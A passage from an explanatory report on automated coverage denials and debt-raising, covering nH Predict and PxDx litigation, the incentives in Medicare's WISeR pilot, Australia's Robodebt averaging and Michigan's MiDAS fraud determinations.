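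CVS's rates were more stable overall, but the number of post-acute care requests that needed its approval grew by 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while its enrolment grew by about 40%. In April 2021 it began using an artificial intelligence program to reduce spending on nursing facilities. It first expected to save about $4 million a year, and within seven months it was projecting savings of more than $77 million over three years from an expanded version. Neither projection separates savings on unnecessary care from savings on care that patients needed.

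### Where 0.2% and 90% come from

At the start of the Lokken complaint, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth knows its program has a 90% error rate and keeps using it because the company also knows that only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana repeats the 0.2% figure in almost the same words.

A footnote in the Lokken complaint traces the 0.2% appeal rate to KFF's analysis of 2021 claims in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. That rate covers bills for care already given to marketplace patients, who are mostly too young for Medicare, and includes no Medicare Advantage patients. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed nearly 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023, almost sixty times the marketplace rate. Neither rate measures how many patients appeal when an insurer ends a nursing stay.

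The figure also can't show what UnitedHealth knew, because KFF published it in February 2023, seven months after the company ended Lokken's coverage. UnitedHealth's own appeal records would be much better evidence. The little that is public from them suggests instead that appeals were common, because the working group that discussed predicting appeals in January 2023 was responding to what its notes called "a high level of appeals."

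The 90% figure has even weaker support. The plaintiffs allege, without citing a source, that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before administrative law judges. They make the allegation "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for something they believe without direct proof. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure appears to relate to data from the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans. The plaintiffs do cite a source for a second figure, that more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials are reversed, but UnitedHealth disputes that this is true of its own denials.

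The plaintiffs themselves say that an appeal against a nursing cut-off, like those Lokken repeatedly lost, goes first to a Quality Improvement Organization. The 90% figure leaves out these organizations, so it may miss most of the appeals that are relevant to nH Predict.

Even if both numbers were correct, they would not establish a 90% error rate for all denials, because nobody would have re-examined the 99.8% that were not appealed.

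### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," is a much simpler program than nH Predict. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or treatment. When a bill arrives, the software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes into a batch for a company doctor to reject as not medically necessary.

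ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors signed off these batches without opening patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A doctor who signed off a batch with one click wouldn't have looked at each claim for even that long.

If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of review costs about seven cents. If, as before, each appeal costs the insurer $100 to handle and 80% of appeals succeed, and 5% of people appeal, then wrongly denying a claim is profitable when the claim is worth more than about $5. If a doctor spent $150 worth of time on each file, the threshold would be about $161. The procedures on Cigna's list typically cost a few hundred dollars, according to former employees, so the company could have paid for a real review of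 many of them and still saved money by denying them, but it would have saved much less.

The 5% figure is Cigna's own estimate, found by ProPublica in a corporate document, of how many people would appeal a PxDx denial. It doesn't cover Cigna's other denials or measure how many people actually appealed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to PxDx a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. It estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, despite acknowledging in the presentation that customers would have a bad experience and might pay more themselves.

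None of this shows how many PxDx denials were wrong. A mismatch between codes often means that a doctor ordered a test without good reason, or that a billing clerk typed the wrong code and can resubmit the claim. But some patients have a good reason that isn't on the insurer's list, and the insurer's doctor can't find it without opening the patient's file.

Cigna called ProPublica's account biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the program only matches codes and is not artificial intelligence. It also said that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. That last point is correct, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for a test she has already had.

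### The insurers' defence

UnitedHealth's main defence is that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations," as a spokesman for its Optum division told Payerchin. He described the tool as a guide that helps the company tell families and carers what assistance a patient may need in the facility and at home, and said that coverage follows Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In a later statement, which appears in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that the lawsuit was unfounded and misrepresented the work of "experienced and compassionate clinicians."

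Notes on a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes were mistaken if they meant the program decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes or for whom.

All three companies told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every final denial on medical grounds. Humana's written policy requires clinicians to keep the authority to decide, which is why the company prefers the term "augmented intelligence". The subcommittee found no evidence showing how far Humana used automation to deny requests, but it noted that the policy's wording might leave contractors such as naviHealth more freedom. Reviewers at CVS could see the software's notes, but the company said it did not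 direct them to consult the notes.

These statements could all be true without resolving the central dispute. A medical director may sign every denial, but the forecast may still determine which files reach her and when, particularly if the coordinators who prepare them have to meet a target. CMS made a similar distinction in its February 2024 Medicare guidance, which told insurers that software could help predict a length of stay but that they had to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. It didn't explain how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision.

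Insurers also have a medical argument for reviewing post-acute care closely. Medicare Advantage patients have long used less of it than people in traditional Medicare, and some studies have found that they do as well or better, with fewer returns to hospital, for example. If so, at least some of the extra care was unnecessary. But most of those studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose.

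The companies also say they have been cutting back on prior authorization. UnitedHealthcare announced in 2023 that it would reduce its prior authorization volume by nearly 20%. According to the subcommittee, the insurers' cuts up to October 2024 did not reduce the requirements for post-acute care. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to all three insurers in July 2026 to ask for more records (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

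Mello sees promise in using AI to approve routine requests quickly, but she is unsympathetic to insurers' complaint that critics treat them unfairly. She told Stanford Health Policy that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims."

### The lawsuits in late 2026

The case against UnitedHealth is the most extensively documented, and it is now narrower than the opening pages of the complaint suggest. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides several of the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise by using nH Predict instead.

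UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents, some going back to 2017:

- its policies for nursing facility claims, and its analyses of nH Predict
- records of what the program's developers wanted it to achieve, including whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions
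- any savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth
- evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend post-acute care
- reviews of nH Predict by its internal AI board, and documents about government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute claims

The evaluation and discipline records should show whether the 1% target existed. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the program's source code, rules or underlying data, because the judge saw no connection between them and the contract claims. The plaintiffs will therefore find it hard to test the program's forecasts. They may not need to, because letting even an accurate program make the decisions would break a promise that physicians would make them. For the same reason, a verdict for either side might reveal little about how many denials were wrong.

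The plaintiffs have since argued, in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. On that theory, even members who never received a denial could have a claim. UnitedHealth wants to respond that the plaintiffs can't challenge premiums it filed with regulators.

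The company denied liability in its September 2026 answer and noted that the court had not certified a class, which would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists four later scheduling orders, the latest on 18 September, so these dates may have changed.

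JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023, also over nH Predict. A judge allowed that case to continue in August 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Healthcare Claim Denial Litigation*, a website that tracks such suits. Cigna's customers sued over PxDx in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. There may have been further developments in both cases since those rulings.

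## Medicare's WISeR pilot: vendors paid for denials that stand

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026, the government pays private vendors to review doctors' requests for coverage. Under the public payment rule, a vendor earns a fee for each denial that stands and nothing for an approval. Private insurers keep what they don't spend, but outsiders have had to use leaked records and court filings to work out how much that influences their decisions.

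The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one vendor for each state, and should run until the end of 2031. Traditional Medicare already required prior authorization for a few services. The pilot adds procedures that can usually wait, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck and knee operations, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS encourages the vendors to use AI.

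### From request to denial

A doctor who wants to perform one of these procedures can send the vendor a request with the patient's records. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians.

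She can also treat the patient without asking first. The vendor then requests records and reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. If she doesn't send the records within 45 days, Medicare refuses to pay.

A Medicare patient can appeal only after Medicare refuses to pay a bill. To contest the vendor's denial on appeal, she needs a doctor who will perform the procedure anyway and bill for it, knowing that Medicare will refuse at first. If she goes without the procedure, she can't appeal and depends on her doctor's office to resubmit the request.

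### The fee

When a vendor denies a prior authorization request and the denial stands, CMS pays it

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − WISeR discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would have spent. CMS calculates it by averaging what Medicare paid in the state over the previous 12 months for the procedure and most of the same-day services doctors billed with it, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without the pilot. If Medicare's regular contractors refused 5% of claims for the procedure in 2025 as medically unnecessary, the discount is 5%. The quality multiplier depends on a score for the accuracy and speed of the vendor's decisions, among other things.

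For a procedure with a $4,000 benchmark and a 5% discount, CMS credits the vendor with saving $3,800. A quarter of that is $950, which the quality score can reduce slightly.

| Vendor's quality score | Multiplier | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $950 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $902.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $855 |

For treatment that has already happened, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount it would have paid on that particular bill.

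The vendor gets no fee if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the first decision and wins approval, or if somebody successfully appeals the unpaid bill. It therefore earns more when people give up contesting denials. Suppose a vendor issues 1,000 denials, 400 of them wrong, and earns $950 for each one that stands. If doctors get all 400 reversed, the vendor earns $570,000 from the other 600. If doctors give up on half of the wrong denials, 800 stand and the vendor earns $760,000, with the extra $190,000 coming entirely from denials of patients who qualified for the procedure.

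Under the general formula for the gain from a wrong denial, a decision-maker that pays for a doctor's review must keep about 18% of the savings to profit from denying a $1,000 claim. The vendor here gets almost 24% of a larger sum.

Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* and Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* give a lower figure for the vendors' share, up to 20% of savings, citing a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The difference may come from an earlier version of the contract. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, but its list of revisions doesn't show whether the rate changed. In its invitation to vendors, *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS promised a percentage of savings but didn't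 specify the rate. In January 2026 CMS still hadn't given lawmakers details of the contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The 20% could also be an estimate of what remains after deductions, but under the current formula a vendor with a top quality score would receive 20% of the benchmark only if the discount were also 20%.

### How far the safeguards go

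CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a summary of the rules, lists several features of the pilot that CMS argues discourage wrongful denials. Some are much stronger than others.

#### Clinician review

Software may approve a request without human help, but a licensed clinician must review every denial, which makes denials more expensive to issue. However, the vendor supplies the clinician, and the Guide sets no minimum time for the review. Cigna's doctors also signed every PxDx denial, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

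Vendors can also deny requests that contain technical errors or too little documentation. The payment rules don't exclude these denials, as long as the request included basic details such as the patient's Medicare number. A vendor can therefore earn $950 when a busy doctor's office doesn't send a missing page.

It is unclear how much the AI contributes. An anonymous engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* said that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. But CMS's rules leave the decision on each request to the vendor.

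#### The cost of resubmissions

Vendors pay for reviewing every resubmission themselves, which CMS says gives them an incentive to decide correctly the first time. The strength of that incentive depends on the price of the procedure. If a clinician's review costs $150 and approving a request costs almost nothing, a vendor that wrongly denies the $4,000 procedure earns $800 after costs when the doctor gives up and loses $300 when she resubmits once and wins. The vendor would lose money on wrong denials, on average, only if doctors got more than about 73% of them reversed.

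If the benchmark is below about $630, the fee wouldn't cover even the first review, so the vendor would be better off approving the request. The safeguard therefore works best for cheap procedures.

#### One payment per patient

According to the CMS summary, a vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits, so it can't collect a new fee each time it denies the same request. But under the Guide, a request made 120 days or more after the first decision counts as new. If a patient's back still hurts after five months and her doctor tries again, the vendor can collect a second fee for a second denial. If it approves the later request instead, the rules appear to let it keep the fee for the first denial, even though Medicare ends up paying for the procedure.

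#### Taking the fee back

If someone later wins an appeal, CMS takes back the vendor's $950 fee but imposes no automatic penalty, so a wrong denial costs the vendor little more than what it spent on the reviews. Taking back the fee also can't help a patient who never had the procedure, because she has no unpaid bill to appeal.

#### Audits

An audit may be the only way to catch a mistaken denial that nobody contests. CMS plans regular audits to check that decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and the results count towards the quality score, but even a score of zero reduces the vendor's fee by only 10%. At that score, a vendor with 1,000 standing denials would lose $95,000, which it could recover with about 111 more standing denials at the reduced fee.

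CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot. Those penalties could outweigh any gain from wrong denials, so the audits' value depends on how many uncontested denials CMS examines and whether it will act on what it finds.

#### Exempting reliable doctors

Doctors can get an exemption from the reviews if they make at least ten requests during an assessment period of up to a year and the vendor approves at least 90% of them. The first exemptions were due in July 2026. Exemptions last at least a year, during which the vendor can ask for records on no more than ten bills. Vendors may lower the 90% threshold but can't raise it.

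When doctors nearly always follow the rules, this suits both them and the vendor, because they avoid paperwork and it avoids reviewing requests that would rarely earn it a fee. It works less well near the threshold, because the vendor's decisions determine who qualifies. A doctor who makes ten requests and receives one correct denial and one wrong one has an 80% approval rate, so she remains subject to review and the vendor can earn more fees from her requests. A small practice with fewer than ten requests can't qualify.

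### What EFF obtained

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released over 800 more in October.

The best-documented problem is delay. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF, and in January two vendors missed the three-day target on a significant number of requests. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

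- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients at all.
- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

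Missing letters matter because a doctor can't answer an objection she hasn't seen. If she gives up, or takes more than 120 days to resubmit, the vendor may earn a fee partly because of its own poor service. Carelessness is a plausible explanation for the missing letters, though, because the pilot began only about six months after CMS announced it. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they hadn't affected its medical reviews.

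Innovaccer's case is hard to explain as an attempt to profit from denials. About a month before launch, it warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approving everything would have earned it no fees. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits in March. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which doctors need when they bill Medicare for an approved procedure. Others described patients crying in pain. These complaints came through a feedback form, so they can't show how common such problems were.

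Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These counts don't show how many denials were wrong. The pilot is meant to stop procedures that Medicare's rules don't cover, so a high denial rate would be the intended result if doctors were requesting many of them. Doctors may also have gotten some of the denials reversed later. Estimating how many were wrong would require deciding a sample of the denied requests again, as the inspector general's staff did for Medicare Advantage.

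Other accounts of delay agree with the records. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous." In April, sixteen hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

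### First answers and later ones

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports a Washington Post analysis of approvals in Texas, which EFF cited in its lawsuit. The vendor there initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% "after human review". The rules already require a clinician to review every first denial, so the later approvals probably followed resubmissions.

If both percentages describe the same requests, the vendor first denied 38 of every 100 and later approved 22 of those, reversing about 58% of its denials. Appeals in Medicare Advantage overturn only about 10% of denials, although that figure leaves out requests that doctors correct and send again. Unlimited resubmissions may therefore correct many of the mistakes and much of the incomplete paperwork. The vendor would earn fees on the remaining 16 requests if nobody won an appeal. The figures don't show how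 many of those 16 patients qualified.

Healthcare Dive compares the Texas results with Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly approved 92% of requests nationally. The comparison is weaker evidence against the pilot than it seems, because CMS chose procedures it thought doctors overused. Even a perfectly accurate reviewer would probably approve a smaller share of them than of medical requests in general.

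### The case for the pilot

One argument for WISeR is that traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor earns more by performing a procedure that the patient doesn't need. CMS's notice establishing the pilot, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), cites an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is waste. Advisers to Congress estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients. One study that CMS cites estimated that treatment by health care providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

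Prior authorization has reduced Medicare spending before. After CMS introduced it for eyelid surgery, Botox injections and three other kinds of outpatient procedure, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar rule for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. AI could also shorten the wait for a decision. In a test by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an automated system could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures immediately.

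This is reasonable evidence for reviewing overused procedures, but not for paying reviewers a share of the savings. Medicare's regular contractors ran the earlier programs, and CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, so they earned nothing extra from a denial. The share-of-savings fee protects taxpayers from paying for useless reviews, because CMS owes nothing unless the vendor prevents some spending. But it also gives the reviewer a financial stake in the decision.

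Skin substitutes are the most obvious target. They account for the vast majority of spending on the pilot's services and of the growth in that spending, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, which InsuranceNewsNet reprinted. But rising prices mainly caused that growth, and prior authorization doesn't directly affect prices. A vendor can refuse a skin substitute for a patient who doesn't need one, but Medicare still pays the high price for patients who do. The pilot also reviews skin substitutes only in states whose Medicare contractor has a coverage policy for them. KFF expected a modest effect in the first year.

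### Fewer procedures

The first study of the results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a large database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that, relative to the trend elsewhere, back-pain injections fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, so the pilot probably caused the drop.

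The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in the other services went from 21% to 18%. Barnett suggested in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting, in which case the extra paperwork might eventually change little about who gets care. The backlogs may also have postponed some injections from the first quarter to the second, which would exaggerate the early drop and hide part of the later one.

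Neprash said it isn't yet clear from the study whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026) takes a more favourable view of the program, calling the care low value in the title, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, but accepts that some patients might benefit from these procedures. A procedure can be poor value for most patients and still be right for a few, and the totals don't show which patients went without it.

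The totals also include patients whose doctors never sent a request. The vendor earns no fee in those cases, but there is also no denial for anyone to reverse or audit. If the paperwork discourages doctors from requesting treatment for patients who qualify, approval and appeal figures will not include those patients.

### The fight in Congress

Legal objections have focused on how the pilot began. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, ruled that CMS's founding notice was a rule, not just guidance as the health department had argued, and that the department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the new reviews could change the outcome of claims and so substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. The decision did not address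 whether the vendors' denials were correct, and the pilot continued.

Congress can cancel such a rule by passing a resolution. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to do so. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Democrats had written to CMS in June to ask for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

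Opposition in the House has been less partisan. Its Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on the pilot, but the final spending package left the ban out. The Republican-led committee approved another ban in a June 2026 spending bill. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

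CMS has said it may add more vendors, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions, some of which would need urgent decisions. CMS had started with procedures that could wait because it recognised that delays to other care could harm patients.

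## Automated debts and cut-offs in public benefits

An insurer gains from a wrong denial by keeping money. A benefits agency can also demand back money it paid years earlier, and if the person doesn't respond, the claim becomes a debt. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands made such claims in bulk, using software to choose whom to pursue or calculate the amounts, and many of the people they pursued owed little or nothing. American states now use similar data checks to decide who keeps public health insurance. In all these cases the money went to public budgets or a penalty fund, so governments could gain when people didn't respond, even if nobody was seeking a profit.

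### Robodebt: an average treated as a payslip

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015. The department compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method officials called "averaging" or "smoothing".

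Daniel Reid is an invented claimant, and the benefit rules here are simplified. His benefit is $500 a fortnight. He can earn $150 a fortnight before his benefit is reduced, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. From July to December he works full-time, earns $26,000 and claims nothing. In January he loses the job, claims the benefit and truthfully declares no earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, and his employer's return lists the whole year as his period of work.

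| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Reid's real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit he received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the software would allow | not claimed | $75 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525. A 10% penalty raises the debt to $6,077.50, although Reid was entitled to all $6,500 he received.

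Averaging would have worked if Reid had earned the same amount every fortnight. Almost nobody who earned money while on these benefits had such steady earnings, according to Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Whiteford points out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

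Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone who earns $300 every second fortnight and declares none of it owes $75 each time, but their average is $150 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released this figure in a summary of the 2023 report by a Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry.

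### Disproving the debt

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would examine the file, talk to the person and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. Under Robodebt, according to the inquiry's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department gave the person an income figure and told them to go online and explain the discrepancy, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they didn't respond, or couldn't supply details that the department accepted, it applied the average.

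Ellen Prather needed notes from a clinic she had visited recently. Reid might need payslips he had never had reason to keep, from a café that had since closed. If he had moved and missed the letter, he might first hear of the debt when the department took his tax refund. The department could also deduct money from his current benefits or pass the debt to a private collector. It paid collectors a commission on what they recovered, whether or not the debt was real.

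Removing the compliance officer made it possible to pursue far more people. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, contrasts about 20,000 manually calculated debts a year with 20,000 automated ones a week.

A public argument about accuracy overlooked the people who hadn't replied to the department's letters. The department disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The department rejected that label, with some reason, since a letter asking about a discrepancy was not yet a debt. But the 80% figure didn't measure accuracy either, because it included debts calculated from an average when people hadn't answered.

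### Losing quietly

Terry Carney, who wrote the 2026 article, is a law professor and a former member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 he ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt in that case from salary records, which it had the power to obtain. The department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's earnings.

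By accepting its defeat at the tribunal's first tier, the department lost one debt but was able to keep using the method that had produced it. The first tier did not publish benefits decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the case and its findings public. A later appeal to the Federal Court could have produced a precedent that bound the department in every similar case.

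Losing at the tribunal cost the department little. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the faulty debts reached the tribunal, or roughly 400 out of 794,000. The average debt was about $2,200, so if the department had lost all 400 cases and given up those debts, it would have forgone less than $900,000. A binding ruling against averaging put about $1.75 billion at risk. Nobody knows how many people gave up after asking the department for a review, because it did not label robodebt cases in its files.

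Carney said the department usually "rapidly appealed" when a tribunal ruling threatened a major policy, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). In a 2018 case, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, dropped an appeal that had already begun. Internal legal advice had noted that the appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach".

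The government said in its defence that it wanted to spare claimants further litigation. The Royal Commission thought "one is entitled to be cynical" about this. It also found disorganisation, because neither department had a proper system for reviewing tribunal decisions for common features. Disorganisation could explain why officials overlooked the first few rulings, but not the 2018 advice, whose author understood what an appeal would expose.

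The same thing happened in the Federal Court, where a woman named Masterton challenged her debt on 4 February 2019 and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. By October, the government's barrister had advised that it had no "properly arguable defence" to her claim. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, and eight days later the court made orders finding Amato's debt unlawful.

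The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier benefits decisions that involve significant points of law, and that the departments track them. The new tribunal can now refer a systemic problem to the department responsible, which has three months to report what it has done. Carney sees this as a considerable advance but points out that nothing guarantees a remedy. The first referral concerned another error in assigning earnings to fortnights. An advisory council declined to investigate it, though officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly.

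### What Robodebt raised, repaid and cost

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's later figures, which Carney uses, are 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with $1.751 billion to refund or write off.

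The first class action settlement added about $112 million in compensation, which the government distributed in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administrative costs bring the new agreement to $548.5 million, and AAP's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should start before the end of 2026.

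The scheme had lost money even before the second settlement. Ministers had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to set up, run and unwind, a net loss of about $565 million. The government profited from wrong debts only as long as hardly anyone could contest them effectively.

### Did officials count on silence?

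The Royal Commission found that a drive for savings produced Robodebt, but this doesn't show that anyone planned to save money from people who didn't reply. In a mid-2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. The budget is therefore evidence against such a plan, since anyone relying on people not to reply would have forecast more non-responses.

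Once officials knew that many people were not responding, they accepted it. If the pilot's result held at full scale, about 520,000 of the 866,857 possible overpayments on the department's original list would become debts based on averages, and those debts would probably be inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped them from sending it in writing. The Royal Commission found that by 2017 the minister in charge knew that many people had entered no information and that their debts were likely to be wrong. He required a manual step before staff could apply an average, but he kept the averaging.

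The judge who approved the first settlement was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said that between "a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose a stuff-up", according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). The Royal Commission later found that officials had held legal advice against the proposal since 2014 and had hidden it from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

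In 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people whom the Robodebt Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). One had misled officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*), and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. There was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026). These findings concern what officials hid about the scheme's legality and don't show that anyone built it around people's failure to respond.

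### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a failure to reply as evidence of dishonesty. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency could use its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud and decide their cases without any staff review.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the software allegedly worked. When it detected a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software determined that they had committed fraud. It also spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. Robodebt later made the same mistake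 by spreading earnings evenly across fortnights.

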